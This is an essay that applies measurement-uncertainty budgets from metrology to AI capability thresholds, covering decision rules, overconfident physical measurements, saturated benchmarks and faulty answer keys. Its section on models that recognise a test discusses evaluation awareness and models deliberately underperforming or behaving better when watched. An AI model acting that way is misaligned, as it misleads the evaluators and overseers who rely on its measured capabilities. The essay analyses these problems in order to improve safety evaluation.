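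Better data could also lower the limit, because it might show that a correction was too small. Suppose fine-tuning experiments narrow the shortfall to between 1.5 and 2 doublings. The uncertainty falls by three quarters, but the correction rises from 1 to 1.75 doublings, and the acceptance limit drops to 1.6 hours. If the experiments instead put the shortfall between zero and half a doubling, the limit rises to 4.4 hours. A developer that expects a large shortfall therefore has a commercial reason not to run the experiments, since the less precise estimate gives it a higher limit.

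Reducing measurement uncertainty can lower the rates of both wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, whereas moving the acceptance limit can lower one only by raising the other. In a factory example from JCGM, a measuring system five times as precise cuts the share of items wrongly accepted from 0.1 to 0.04 percent and the share wrongly rejected from 1.5 to 0.07 percent. Whether the improvement is worthwhile depends on the price of the better system. An AI developer would compare the cost of more testing with the cost of safeguards that its models do not yet need.

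### Why not demand 99.9999 percent?

A 5 percent chance of a mistake may seem far too high for a threshold that concerns weapons or a loss of control over AI research. A developer could raise the multiplier in the formula to get more confidence, but JCGM's doubts about very high confidence levels apply here too, because the developer knows little about the extremes of its distributions and its combined standard uncertainty is itself uncertain.

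The table below shows how much those two problems matter here. All three columns use the same best estimate and standard uncertainty. The first assumes that the true values of E and P cannot pass their limits. The second assumes that the total is normally distributed. The third allows for limited evidence by using the nine degrees of freedom calculated earlier.

| Tolerated chance of H above 40 hours | Real limits | Normal distribution | Nine degrees of freedom |
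|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.0 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 58 minutes | 51 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 27 minutes | 18 minutes | 25 seconds |

At 1 in 20, the three acceptance limits are within about 10 percent of one another. At 1 in a million, the highest is about 65 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from assumptions that no test of the model has checked. If a developer claimed 99.9999 percent confidence based on such a budget, that figure would reflect its choice of distribution.

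One alternative is to leave out probabilities and combine the worst cases, as Mehta's proposal does with its intervals. Setting h, r and Δt two standard uncertainties above their best estimates, and E and P at their upper limits, makes H about 150 hours. To keep that worst case under 40 hours, the measured horizon could be no more than about half an hour. This rule needs no distribution or correlations, but it depends on the limits, so a developer can weaken it without anyone noticing by choosing narrower ones.

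Another option is to avoid relying on one measurement for all the safety. A model above the threshold without the stronger safeguards is dangerous, but it won't always cause a catastrophe. If the chance of false acceptance is 5 percent, and the chance that such a model causes the feared harm is 1 percent (both figures are invented), the combined chance is 1 in 2,000. Basic safeguards on every model, monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw a model could lower it further. The budget then has to support only a moderate level of confidence, where it is most reliable. The weakness of this approach is that the chance of such a model causing harm is at least as hard to estimate as anything in the budget.

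Koessler and colleagues (2024) propose setting thresholds in terms of risk, using data on the harms that AI systems cause. Bova and colleagues mention this related proposal but use capability thresholds in their own model because those data are hard to obtain.

### Who should choose the tolerated risk?

The 5 percent in the example is a choice rather than a result of the budget. JCGM calls choices of tolerance and acceptance limits "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of getting them wrong. It adds that if the aim is to minimise cost, a suitable economic model turns the choice of limits into a calculation.

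A simple version of that calculation compares two expected costs. Let p be the probability that a model is above the threshold, A the cost of wrongly accepting it and R the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting the model has an expected cost of p × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Accepting is cheaper as long as p is less than

R / (R + A)

If a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, the highest tolerable probability of false acceptance is 1 in 20. A developer that uses a 95 percent rule is therefore acting as if missing safeguards were only 19 times as bad as unnecessary ones. If they are a thousand times as bad, the tolerable probability is about 1 in 1,000, which is in the part of the table where the assumptions about distributions matter a great deal.

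A false rejection burdens the developer with unnecessary safeguards and delays, while the public bears most of the harm from a false acceptance. In ordinary testing, according to ILAC, the recipients of a statement of conformity specify the decision rule and therefore take the risk of false acceptance or rejection. An AI developer that writes its own policy is both the manufacturer and the laboratory, and it also chooses the rule, although most of the people who bear the risk have no part in the decision.

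This is an argument for having a regulator choose the tolerated risk, as already happens for some laboratories. Where legislation mandates a decision rule, ILAC requires laboratories to follow it. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) goes further and sets the guard band itself. It multiplies the largest standard uncertainty it allows by 1.645 and adds the result to its limit for the substance, so all laboratories use the same decision limit however precise their own measurements are. According to ILAC, regulators often allow for uncertainty indirectly, in ways like this, so that acceptance doesn't depend on which laboratory did the work.

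A fixed guard band would remove an AI developer's incentive to understate its uncertainty, since a smaller figure would no longer raise its acceptance limit. It would also remove the reward for better tests. If each developer uses its own uncertainty, one that elicits its models' capabilities carefully can accept a higher score than one that does not.

A regulator could keep some of both by fixing the tolerated probability and the largest uncertainty it will accept, and letting developers calculate their own guard bands for outsiders to check. The developer might object that it knows its models and the costs of delay better than any regulator does. That knowledge is relevant to the entries in the budget and to R, but it gives the developer no special authority over A, the cost to everyone else.

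The choice of figure also has to account for how many times a developer will use it. If a developer accepted fifteen models over several years, each with a 5 percent chance of being above the threshold, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be 54 percent. If the errors had a common cause, such as the same weakness in every round of elicitation, the chance of any false acceptance would be lower, but any that occurred would probably involve several models. A rule for a single resistor can ignore this, because one bad resistor does not make the others more dangerous.

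## How well do uncertainty budgets work in metrology itself?

A calculated 5 percent risk of wrongly accepting a model is accurate only if the standard uncertainty behind it is about right. Physicists and chemists have checked their stated uncertainties by comparing old results with newer ones and laboratories with one another. The stated uncertainties were too small more often than too large, and sometimes far too small. The best national laboratories do much better, though mainly on quantities they understand very well.

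### The record for physical constants

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed past measured and recommended values for constants such as the speed of light. The reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. To measure by how much, they devised a "surprise index", the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 of the old result's standard deviations away from it. If errors were normal and of the stated size, the index would be 2 percent. It actually ranged from about 10 to 40 percent, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*.

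The speed of light shows how a stated uncertainty can be too small. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4, a range that includes today's value of 299,792.458. In 1941 he replaced it with a weighted average of eight measurements, 299,776, also give or take 4. That was too low by about four times the stated uncertainty. The US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP 2008), which redrew Henrion and Fischhoff's chart of the recommended values, notes that their stated uncertainty excluded the current best estimate for about 25 years. The recommended values of Planck's constant, Avogadro's number and the charge and mass of the electron had similar histories.

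Birge's eight measurements came from six investigators using four different methods, and they agreed about twice as well as their uncertainties predicted. Birge later reported that his colleague Ernest Lawrence had an explanation for this apparently strong confirmation. Lawrence said that an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value keeps searching for errors until it comes close, and then stops. Physicists call this a bandwagon effect.

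Birge's treatment of the data had also narrowed the range. The readings from one of the eight measurements had a sharp peak and long tails. Birge attributed the tails to bad observations and gave the result an uncertainty of 6 kilometres per second. The standard deviation of all the readings was about 13 kilometres per second, and today's value is only about 1.3 standard deviations from the result.

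The correction came from people who used the speed of light to measure distances. British engineers guiding bombers by radar in the Second World War found that the official value gave wrong distances. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, found the same discrepancy when he compared its distances with ones measured on the ground. In 1949 he published a value of 299,792.4 km/s.

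### Forty-one thousand measurements

Constants might be a special case, so Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the pair's combined standard uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and the errors normally distributed, about 5 percent of pairs would differ by more than two standard uncertainties, and fewer than one in a million by more than five.

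| Kind of measurement | Pairs differing by more than 2 | Pairs differing by more than 5 | Multiple needed to cover 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Key comparisons between national laboratories | 23% | 6.2% | 5.7 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
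| Normal distribution, for reference | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

The key comparisons in the second row are formal exercises in which national laboratories measure the same standard. They should represent the state of the art, yet covering 95 percent of pairs takes 5.7 standard uncertainties instead of the usual 2. The comparisons in the first row are the least exposed to bandwagon effects, because the laboratories do not know the expected answer or one another's results. Physics measurements might agree less well if experimenters also lacked this information.

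Uncertainty budgets work better for some measurements than for others. Bailey looked at the six national laboratories that had reported the most results on physical standards such as length, mass and voltage, and found that their disagreements were fairly close to normally distributed. The same laboratories' disagreements had heavy tails in chemistry, for example when they measured mercury in salmon. Careful staff and a good procedure for drawing up budgets did not make up for a less well understood measurement. AI evaluation is more like the chemical measurements than the physical ones.

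Some of the large disagreements are mistakes, which no budget lists. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 units, which was far from correct, with an uncertainty of less than one. Others come from effects that nobody had thought of. For five years, physicists at the LEP particle collider did not know that nearby electric trains were disturbing their measurements. Current leaking from the rails flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and changed its magnetic field.

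Experience doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence, either. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, followed successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime. The errors and the stated uncertainties both shrank over the years, but the ratio of error to stated uncertainty did not fall.

### Forecasts do worse

Three of the entries in an AI capability budget are partly or wholly forecasts, so the record of forecasts may be a better guide to its reliability than the record of physical measurements. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections for 1985 and US energy projections for 1990 with what happened. Both sets of projections were much more overconfident than the physical measurements, even though he left out the worst cases, including about a quarter of the energy forecasts. Later energy forecasts were somewhat more accurate but had narrower ranges,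 so they were just as overconfident.

His remedy is to widen a stated uncertainty by a safety factor taken from past errors of the same kind. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give a formula for this, which assumes that the true standard deviation exceeds the stated one by a random factor. Its parameter u is roughly the size of the unsuspected errors relative to those the budget counted. At u = 0 the distribution is normal. Past errors suggest u of about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections. The chance that the true value lies more than two stated standard deviations from the estimate is then about 25 percent for measurements and almost 50 percent for projections, compared with 5 percent for a normal distribution.

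This would sharply lower the limit in the previous section's invented model, where a 5 percent tolerated risk allowed a measured horizon of up to 2.1 hours. At u = 1, the multiplier for the same risk rises from 1.645 to about 3.1, and the limit falls to about 50 minutes. At u = 3, the multiplier is about 6.2 and the limit is about 7 minutes. Nobody knows which value suits AI budgets, because developers have not published enough of them to compare with later results, but assuming zero would be optimistic.

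Overconfidence also distorts decisions about whether to test more. Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that in many, but not all, risk analysis problems, people who start with too narrow a range undervalue new information because they see little chance that it will change their decision. Weather forecasters do give well-calibrated probabilities, but they make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. An AI developer makes few forecasts of this kind, and may never learn the true capability of a model it has withdrawn.

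### Dark uncertainty

*Dark uncertainty* (Thompson and Ellison, 2011) compared uncertainties calculated by the GUM approach in chemistry with the reproducibility standard deviation, which is the spread of results when different laboratories apply a method to the same material. The calculated uncertainties were generally substantially smaller. The missing part is called "dark" because it shows up in the spread of results but not in the budgets.

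In a brief for practising chemists, Thompson and Ellison (2012) report that the observed spread in chemical measurement tends to be 1.5 to 2 times the estimate made by combining listed sources of uncertainty, and can be much larger. When laboratories in one international exercise measured the lead in a sample of tuna, their stated uncertainties implied a standard deviation between laboratories of 0.031 parts per million. The observed figure was 0.122, about four times as large, even after the organisers discounted outliers. Bailey cites their finding that in six of 28 key comparisons the observed spread was more than five times the expected spread.

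A chemist can combine the listed uncertainties correctly and still get too small a total. Suppose a laboratory measures pesticide in food by weighing a sample, extracting the pesticide with a solvent, and comparing the extract with a solution of known strength. The uncertainties of the weights, volumes and instrument readings combine to about 2 percent. Repeating the measurement on prepared samples might show a scatter of 5 to 15 percent, so the laboratory states an uncertainty of about 10 percent. But the equation used to calculate the result has no term for pesticide that stayed in the food, evaporated or broke down during the analysis. These losses can be very large, and they are so hard to characterise that a chemist can seldom put a defensible number on them.

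AI evaluators face a similar difficulty. The elicitation shortfall, which is capability a model has but testing fails to bring out, is also the budget entry with the weakest evidence.

Thompson and Ellison also blame habits. Chemists test their methods on finely ground, well-mixed materials that are easier to analyse than real samples. They learn as students to aim for the smallest possible uncertainty and feel uncomfortable reporting a large one. Laboratories also face commercial pressure, since customers tend to choose the one that appears to offer the lowest uncertainty for the price.

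### The gravitational constant

Physicists still disagree about the value of the gravitational constant, G. Bailey notes that measurements of G are notoriously variable. They make up 89 of the 320 results in his set of physical constants, and the tails of that set become clearly lighter when he removes them. In 2018 a group in China published two values of G, obtained by different methods, each with a stated uncertainty of about 12 parts per million. The values differ by about 45 parts per million, which is 2.7 times their combined uncertainty. The best measurements from different laboratories over recent decades span roughly 500 parts per million.

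CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the constants, combines these results into one number. In its 2018 adjustment, it used 16 measurements and multiplied every stated uncertainty by 3.9, so that every result fell within about two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value. The resulting uncertainty is 22 parts per million, nearly twice that of the best single experiments. The committee had needed a factor of 14 in 2010. The 2022 adjustment left the 2018 value and its uncertainty unchanged.

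Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor leaves the weighted average unchanged, because each experiment keeps its share of the weight. It also treats careful and flawed experiments alike, since nobody knows which is which. The alternative, discarding results judged to be wrong, gives a smaller uncertainty but risks repeating the mistake over the speed of light. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, frames the choice as whether uncertainties should favour safety over precision, and finds that physicists have answered in contrasting ways. The case for enlarging uncertainties is stronger for capability margins, which exist for safety, than in physics, where an inflated uncertainty can hide a real discovery.

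### What does the probability mean?

Metrologists also disagree about the foundations of the method. The GUM's main text uses probability to mean frequency for the scatter of repeated readings and degree of belief for Type B entries. The 2008 Monte Carlo supplement takes a Bayesian approach, using degrees of belief throughout.

For an input with n readings, the main text gives a standard uncertainty of s/√n. The supplement gives the input a Student's t-distribution, whose standard deviation is larger:

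u = √[(n − 1)/(n − 3)] × s/√n

The supplement's figure is 2 percent larger with 50 readings, 13 percent larger with ten, and 73 percent larger with four. With three or fewer readings, the supplement gives no finite figure.

The intervals can differ too. For example, a result might be the sum of two inputs, each the average of four readings with s/√n equal to 1. The main text's method gives a combined uncertainty of 1.41 with six effective degrees of freedom, and so a 95 percent interval of ±3.5. The supplement's method gives ±4.6 from the same data and equation.

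In 2014, JCGM circulated a draft revision that would have aligned the main text with the supplement. Supporters wanted probability to mean the same thing throughout the suite, and argued that only the degree-of-belief meaning applies to every line of a budget. They also thought someone with only four readings should report a larger uncertainty.

The draft met strong opposition. Many laboratories routinely take two or three readings, and under the new rule those readings alone would no longer have supported a standard uncertainty. Others saw no reason to change a method that industry and accreditation bodies had spent twenty years adopting. Frequentist statisticians objected on principle, because they want a 95 percent interval to contain the true value in about 95 percent of uses. In the example above, the main text's narrower interval roughly meets that standard, and the supplement's interval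 contains the true value more than 95 percent of the time.

JCGM did not adopt the draft. The 1995 text and the supplement both remain in force, although they are inconsistent with each other, and the committee has focused on new parts, such as one on building measurement models.

In *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, Bokulich and Parker distinguish two views of what an uncertainty describes. On the older view, it is the possible error in a result, while on the newer one it reflects the limits of current knowledge. Scientists still use both, and sometimes the same scientist uses each in different projects. On the newer view, the error can be large even when the uncertainty is small, because an effect may have gone unrecognised. That makes a budget easier to defend after an unexpected result, but it is little help to someone relying on a safety margin, who cares about the error.

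The dispute over formulas matters less for an AI capability budget than for a calibration laboratory, because the budget's largest entries rest on judgment rather than measurements. The frequency school's test is still useful because, whatever a developer means by 95 percent, outsiders can count how often later results fall outside its ranges, as Henrion and Fischhoff did for physics.

### How laboratories find bad budgets

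Laboratories catch bad budgets mainly by measuring the same thing and comparing results. An organiser sends out identical samples, or passes one object round, and each participant reports a value and an uncertainty without knowing the others' results. If the values differ by more than the reported uncertainties can explain, at least some of the budgets are wrong.

Thompson's *The comparison between reproducibility standard deviations from collaborative trials and proficiency tests* distinguishes collaborative trials, which test one strictly defined procedure by having every laboratory follow it, from proficiency tests, which let laboratories choose their own procedures and so test what customers receive.

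Between comparisons, a laboratory can use check standards to catch drift in its own procedure. It can also hide from its staff how close their result is to the expected one. When physicists at Fermilab in the US measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, an outsider altered the rate of the clock that timed the data by a secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with a further hidden shift. They removed the shifts only after finalising their results, so nobody could stop looking for errors once the answer looked right.

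Some chemists would go further and take the uncertainty from the observed spread between laboratories instead of from a list. Thompson and Ellison call this the "top-down" approach and the GUM's list the "bottom-up" one. Supporters of the top-down approach argue that chemical processes interact in too many ways for anyone to list, while laboratories working separately vary almost everything, including effects nobody has identified. Supporters of the bottom-up approach reply that the spread misses any bias in the method itself, because every laboratory shares it. The brief accepts that both criticisms are usually correct, and treats an uncertainty much smaller than the typical spread between laboratories as suspect. Thompson's *A new focus for quality in chemical measurement* (2014) argues that undue emphasis on one approach to uncertainty has become counterproductive.

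Metrologists need both budgets and comparisons, because a budget shows where the uncertainty comes from and what would reduce it, while a comparison shows whether the total is believable. Even a comparison can mislead if all the participants use similar instruments and models, which is why Bailey expects that truly independent laboratories would disagree more than his data show.

Laboratories also have to put effort into varying the measurement conditions. One study of proficiency tests found that errors much larger than the stated uncertainty were by far the most likely at laboratories that had based that uncertainty on repeating their own measurements. For food analysis, the brief's rule of thumb is that the spread between laboratories is about twice the spread within one. An AI evaluator who reports only the scatter between runs of one harness makes the same mistake of relying on repetition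 under one set of conditions.

### Comparisons between AI evaluators

AI has a few exercises of this kind. In November 2024 the government AI institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore ran a pilot for an international network of such institutes. They tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text, and on its abilities in several languages. They found that seemingly small differences in method, and in how engineers had optimised the model to run, could affect the results. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents, and in these rounds automated judges and human reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same answers.

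These rounds resemble early collaborative trials. The institutes were trying to agree on a procedure, and the rounds did not test whether each institute's stated uncertainty was large enough. Such a test would require every participant to submit a budget before seeing the others' results.

Suppose five evaluators each measure one model's time horizon with their own harness and tasks, and each states a standard uncertainty of 0.5 doublings. They report 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours. These results have a standard deviation of 0.98 doublings, about twice the stated uncertainty. The dark uncertainty, the part of the spread that the budgets don't account for, is √(0.98² − 0.5²), or about 0.84 doublings, though five results give only a rough estimate. A developer could add it as a separate line in its budget until someone finds the cause.

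This would be easier in one respect than sending tuna samples around Europe, because every evaluator can have an exact copy of an open model. The developer of a closed model would have to give them all the same version, with the same settings and computation limits.

The comparison would not catch an error that all five shared. If they all missed a technique that an attacker later used, their results could agree closely and all be too low, much like Birge's eight measurements. The radar engineers had no stake in the accepted speed of light. An evaluator who tries to beat the others' elicitation without knowing what score they expect would be closer to the radar engineers' position than a sixth laboratory following the same protocol.

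## Which failures of AI testing would no budget record?

Evaluators who all miss the same elicitation technique can agree closely and still all be wrong. JCGM calls this kind of fault an unrecognised systematic effect, and no budget can include it. JCGM also leaves out blunders, which are mistakes in recording or analysing data, stating that "measures of uncertainty are not intended to account for such mistakes". It expects a proper review to catch most of the large ones but warns that small ones can look like random scatter.

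AI testing has both problems, and the errors can be larger than any line in the invented developer's budget. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which was not a problem when Bell measured her string.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can bound a model's ability from above and below only if the model fails some tasks and passes others. METR relies on this mix, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite, which left little evidence for an upper bound. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12, or 1.2 doublings below and 2.5 above. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally.

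In its February progress report, METR (2026) described its task suite as nearly saturated, only a month after enlarging it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, which helps explain METR's warning about measurements above that length.

Suppose a model solves all five of those tasks in independent attempts. The formula for a run of failures also applies to a run of successes, so the model's success rate on tasks of that length is at least 0.05^(1/5), or 55 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Its 50 percent horizon is therefore probably above 16 hours, but five successes can hardly distinguish a horizon of 200 hours from one of 2,000. Fitting a curve doesn't help if the model has solved every other task too. The fitting program looks for the horizon that makes the results most probable, and when every result is a success,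 a longer horizon always makes them more probable, so the estimate grows without limit.

A symmetric uncertainty would imply that the evaluator knows as much above the estimate as below it. The GUM's rectangular distribution needs an upper limit, which the test does not provide. If an evaluator knows only that the horizon is at least 16 hours and sets the upper limit at 64, the rule gives a correction of one doubling and a standard uncertainty of 0.58 doublings. An upper limit of 256 hours doubles both figures, so the evaluator's choice of limit determines the result.

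Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out the evaluations that Anthropic had used to rule out its lower AI research threshold for earlier models, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no. A budget could include that survey as a Type B judgment, but not as 16 independent readings, because all the respondents worked for Anthropic. Their answers also don't measure how far the model was from the threshold, in doublings or any other unit.

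No adjustment to the budget can replace the missing upper limit. Evaluators need harder tasks, which are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update adds much longer tasks, so the warning about 16 hours applies to the older suite. The added headroom may not last. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the same update, and at that rate models would use up three doublings of headroom in about 11 months. Kinniment and colleagues' title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

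### When the test itself is wrong

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In June 2026 Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of the hardest part, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong.

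OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human reviewers had already screened. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes a February 2026 audit in which the company examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had test cases that reject correct solutions, so a model that solved all 500 problems correctly could fail 82 or more, about 16 percent of the set. The audit also found that advanced models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. A model that remembers the accepted solution may even pass a faulty test that would reject a different correct solution.

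Repeated runs reveal neither error, because a faulty test rejects the same correct solution every time. If faults in a time-horizon suite lowered a model's score by 16 points near its horizon, the measured horizon would be 1.6 doublings too short at the slope of 10 points per doubling used earlier. That error is larger than any single correction in the invented developer's budget.

A budget can cover this kind of mistake once someone looks for it. An evaluator could ask experts to check 50 tasks drawn at random. If five were faulty, the estimated share of faulty tasks would be 10 percent, with a standard uncertainty of about 4 percentage points, which is an ordinary Type A entry. The sample has to be random. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which was a good way to find tests that are too strict but would find few that are too lenient.

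Lenient tests matter for safety in a different way, because they make a model look more able than it is. METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A developer worried about automated research should probably use the lower score, since work that passes a check but is unusable does not speed up research. The budget entry should cover only the faults that probably remain after the evaluator has dealt with the known ones.

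Mistakes in the analysis are harder to sample, and they distort results more as a test suite runs out of hard tasks. METR gives its own curve-fitting mistake, which distorted the time horizons of recent models most, as an example of this growing sensitivity to analysis choices. A mistake that is harmless in the middle of a test's range can therefore be serious near the top.

### Models that recognise a test

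Metrologists are used to instruments that disturb what they measure. A voltmeter draws a little current from the circuit, which lowers the voltage across the resistor being measured. Because this disturbance follows a known law, JCGM can correct for it using the electrical properties of the voltmeter and the resistor, and enters the uncertainty in those properties in the budget.

Evaluators have no such law for AI models. They have measured signs that some models recognise when they are being tested, which they call evaluation awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation by the blogger thezvi, says the company reported more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

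A model that recognises a test may still do its best, in which case the score is sound. But it may also hold back an ability, or behave better than it would elsewhere, and the test then does not measure the behaviour that concerns the developer. JCGM lists unrepresentative samples among the possible sources of uncertainty, but it means samples that differ from the rest of the material, not samples that change because someone is examining them.

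Repeating the test gives false reassurance here. JCGM assumes that repeated readings vary because outside conditions vary slightly. A model that held back in every run would produce low, very consistent scores, so the Type A entry would be small and the result would look precise. Retesting older models would not expose the problem either if awareness of being tested grows from one model to the next.

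A developer would need to know the size of this effect to enter it in a budget. If evaluators knew how much a model's results change when it recognises a test, they could apply a correction, as JCGM does for the voltmeter. They would still have no upper limit for deliberate underperformance, because a model that hides a skill completely gets the same score as a model that lacks it.

The effect of a model holding back fits better in a list of conditions beside the budget. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A developer could similarly state that its margin holds only if the model did not hold back, then give its evidence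 for that condition. That evidence depends on the model's reasoning being informative and the developer's answers being accurate. METR expected that extending its approach to much more capable models would take considerable work.

### A precise total with large risks missing

A critic could use these failures to argue against the whole proposal. The invented developer's calculation ended with an upper value of 38 hours and a 4 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. That 4 percent applies only if the test was sound, the model tried its best and nobody overlooked anything, but someone who sees it in a summary will probably read it as the chance that the model is over the limit. "We judge the model to be well below the threshold" is vaguer, but few readers would mistake it for a measurement.

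Budgets can also misdirect effort. The developer's table ranks its entries by share of variance, so staff will naturally work on the largest ones. A risk missing from the table may get no attention, even if it matters more than all the others.

Warnings also tend to get separated from the numbers they qualify. The interval METR published for Claude Opus 4.6 had an upper end more than ten times its lower end, but METR's staff still felt the need to urge people not to treat the result as certain. After the estimate came out, METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

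Even the unit, doublings of time horizon, can mislead, because some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and the measurement model in doublings treats them as equal. A developer that measured the gain from better prompting on a model with a ten-minute horizon might find several doublings, few of which would carry over to a model with a five-hour horizon.

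The best reply is that these risks also go unrecorded when a developer publishes no budget, and outsiders then have no list to check for gaps. METR's time horizon is a good test of this reply because METR publishes its data and analysis code. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) noticed that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, and recalculated the horizons without that assumption.

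| Change to METR's analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Count people's failed attempts as well as successful ones | Horizons 28 to 47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The first and last rows both concern doubt about human times, but their results are very different. Separate errors largely cancel, as with the ten resistors, but an error shared by every task shifts every horizon by 1.2 doublings. That is more than the combined standard uncertainty of the invented developer's whole budget. The failed attempts add about 0.4 to 0.6 doublings, which would roughly offset the reduction of half a doubling implied by METR's estimate of noise in the human times.

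This is one person's blog post, and AI wrote nearly all the code, so others should check the figures. It is still a good example of work that outsiders can do only when they can see how a number was produced. The author also noticed that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the public data could not test, and asked METR for the data.

The reply is weaker where developers have good reason to keep their tests secret, as in biology. It also depends on outsiders having time to look. Even then, no published list can reveal an effect that nobody has thought of. JCGM warns that the quality of a stated uncertainty depends on "the understanding, critical analysis, and integrity of those who contribute" to it.

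The objection therefore holds against a developer that offers a budget as proof that its model is safe. It is much weaker when a budget shows that a margin is too small. If the known entries alone use up the margin, the developer already has to act. Weak elicitation, faulty answer keys and models that hold back would mean the true margin is even smaller, although leaked questions and lenient checks could mean it is larger.

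### Leaving room for the unknown

A developer could add a line to its budget for unknown effects, although the extra inputs that JCGM suggests, such as one for the resistor's uneven heating, are for effects that someone has already identified. It could base the size of that line on the dark uncertainty found when evaluators compare results, which was 0.84 doublings in the invented exercise with five evaluators. For the developer with the 40-hour threshold, a line of that size would account for nearly half of the combined variance.

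| Change to the invented budget | Highest measured horizon that passes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 hours |
| Total uncertainty may not fall below 1 doubling | 1.9 hours |
| Add 0.84 doublings for unknown effects, centred on zero | 1.4 hours |
| The same line, plus a correction of 0.5 doublings | 1.0 hour |

The last two rows differ because a budget line centred on zero assumes that unknown effects are as likely to overstate a model's capability as to understate it. A developer that thinks undiscovered faults more often hide capability should add a correction as well. It will have little evidence for the size of that correction, and under commercial pressure it could shrink both figures without breaking any rule.

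A regulator could prevent some of this by setting a floor for the total uncertainty, as the Basel rules do for banks' own calculations of risk. With the floor in the table, no developer could claim a standard uncertainty of less than one doubling, however many runs it had made, so developers would gain nothing from improving their tests beyond that point. The floor would also have little effect on a developer whose total is already close to it, and it would not correct errors that shift the best estimate.

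Neither remedy helps with a test at its ceiling, where the best estimate itself is missing. A simpler rule would forbid issuing a budget based on such a test. Evaluators would have to define the ceiling in advance, for example by requiring that the upper end of the statistical interval lie within the range the suite measures reliably. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would meet this requirement on METR's older suite, with an upper end of 350 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview would not, because their upper ends are 66 and 55 hours and the reliable range stops at 16 hours. If a model failed this requirement, its developer would have to treat it as over the threshold, as some companies already do when they cannot rule a capability out.

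Developers might complain that this rule penalizes them for the evaluators' shortage of hard tasks, but it would at least give them a reason to fund new ones. The rule would also change few decisions where the threshold is low. The hypothetical developer accepts a measured horizon of at most 2.1 hours, so a model measured near 16 hours would already have failed. With the same margin, a factor of 19, the older suite's ceiling would affect decisions only at thresholds above about 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. A threshold defined by the ability to replace a company's researchers could easily be that high.
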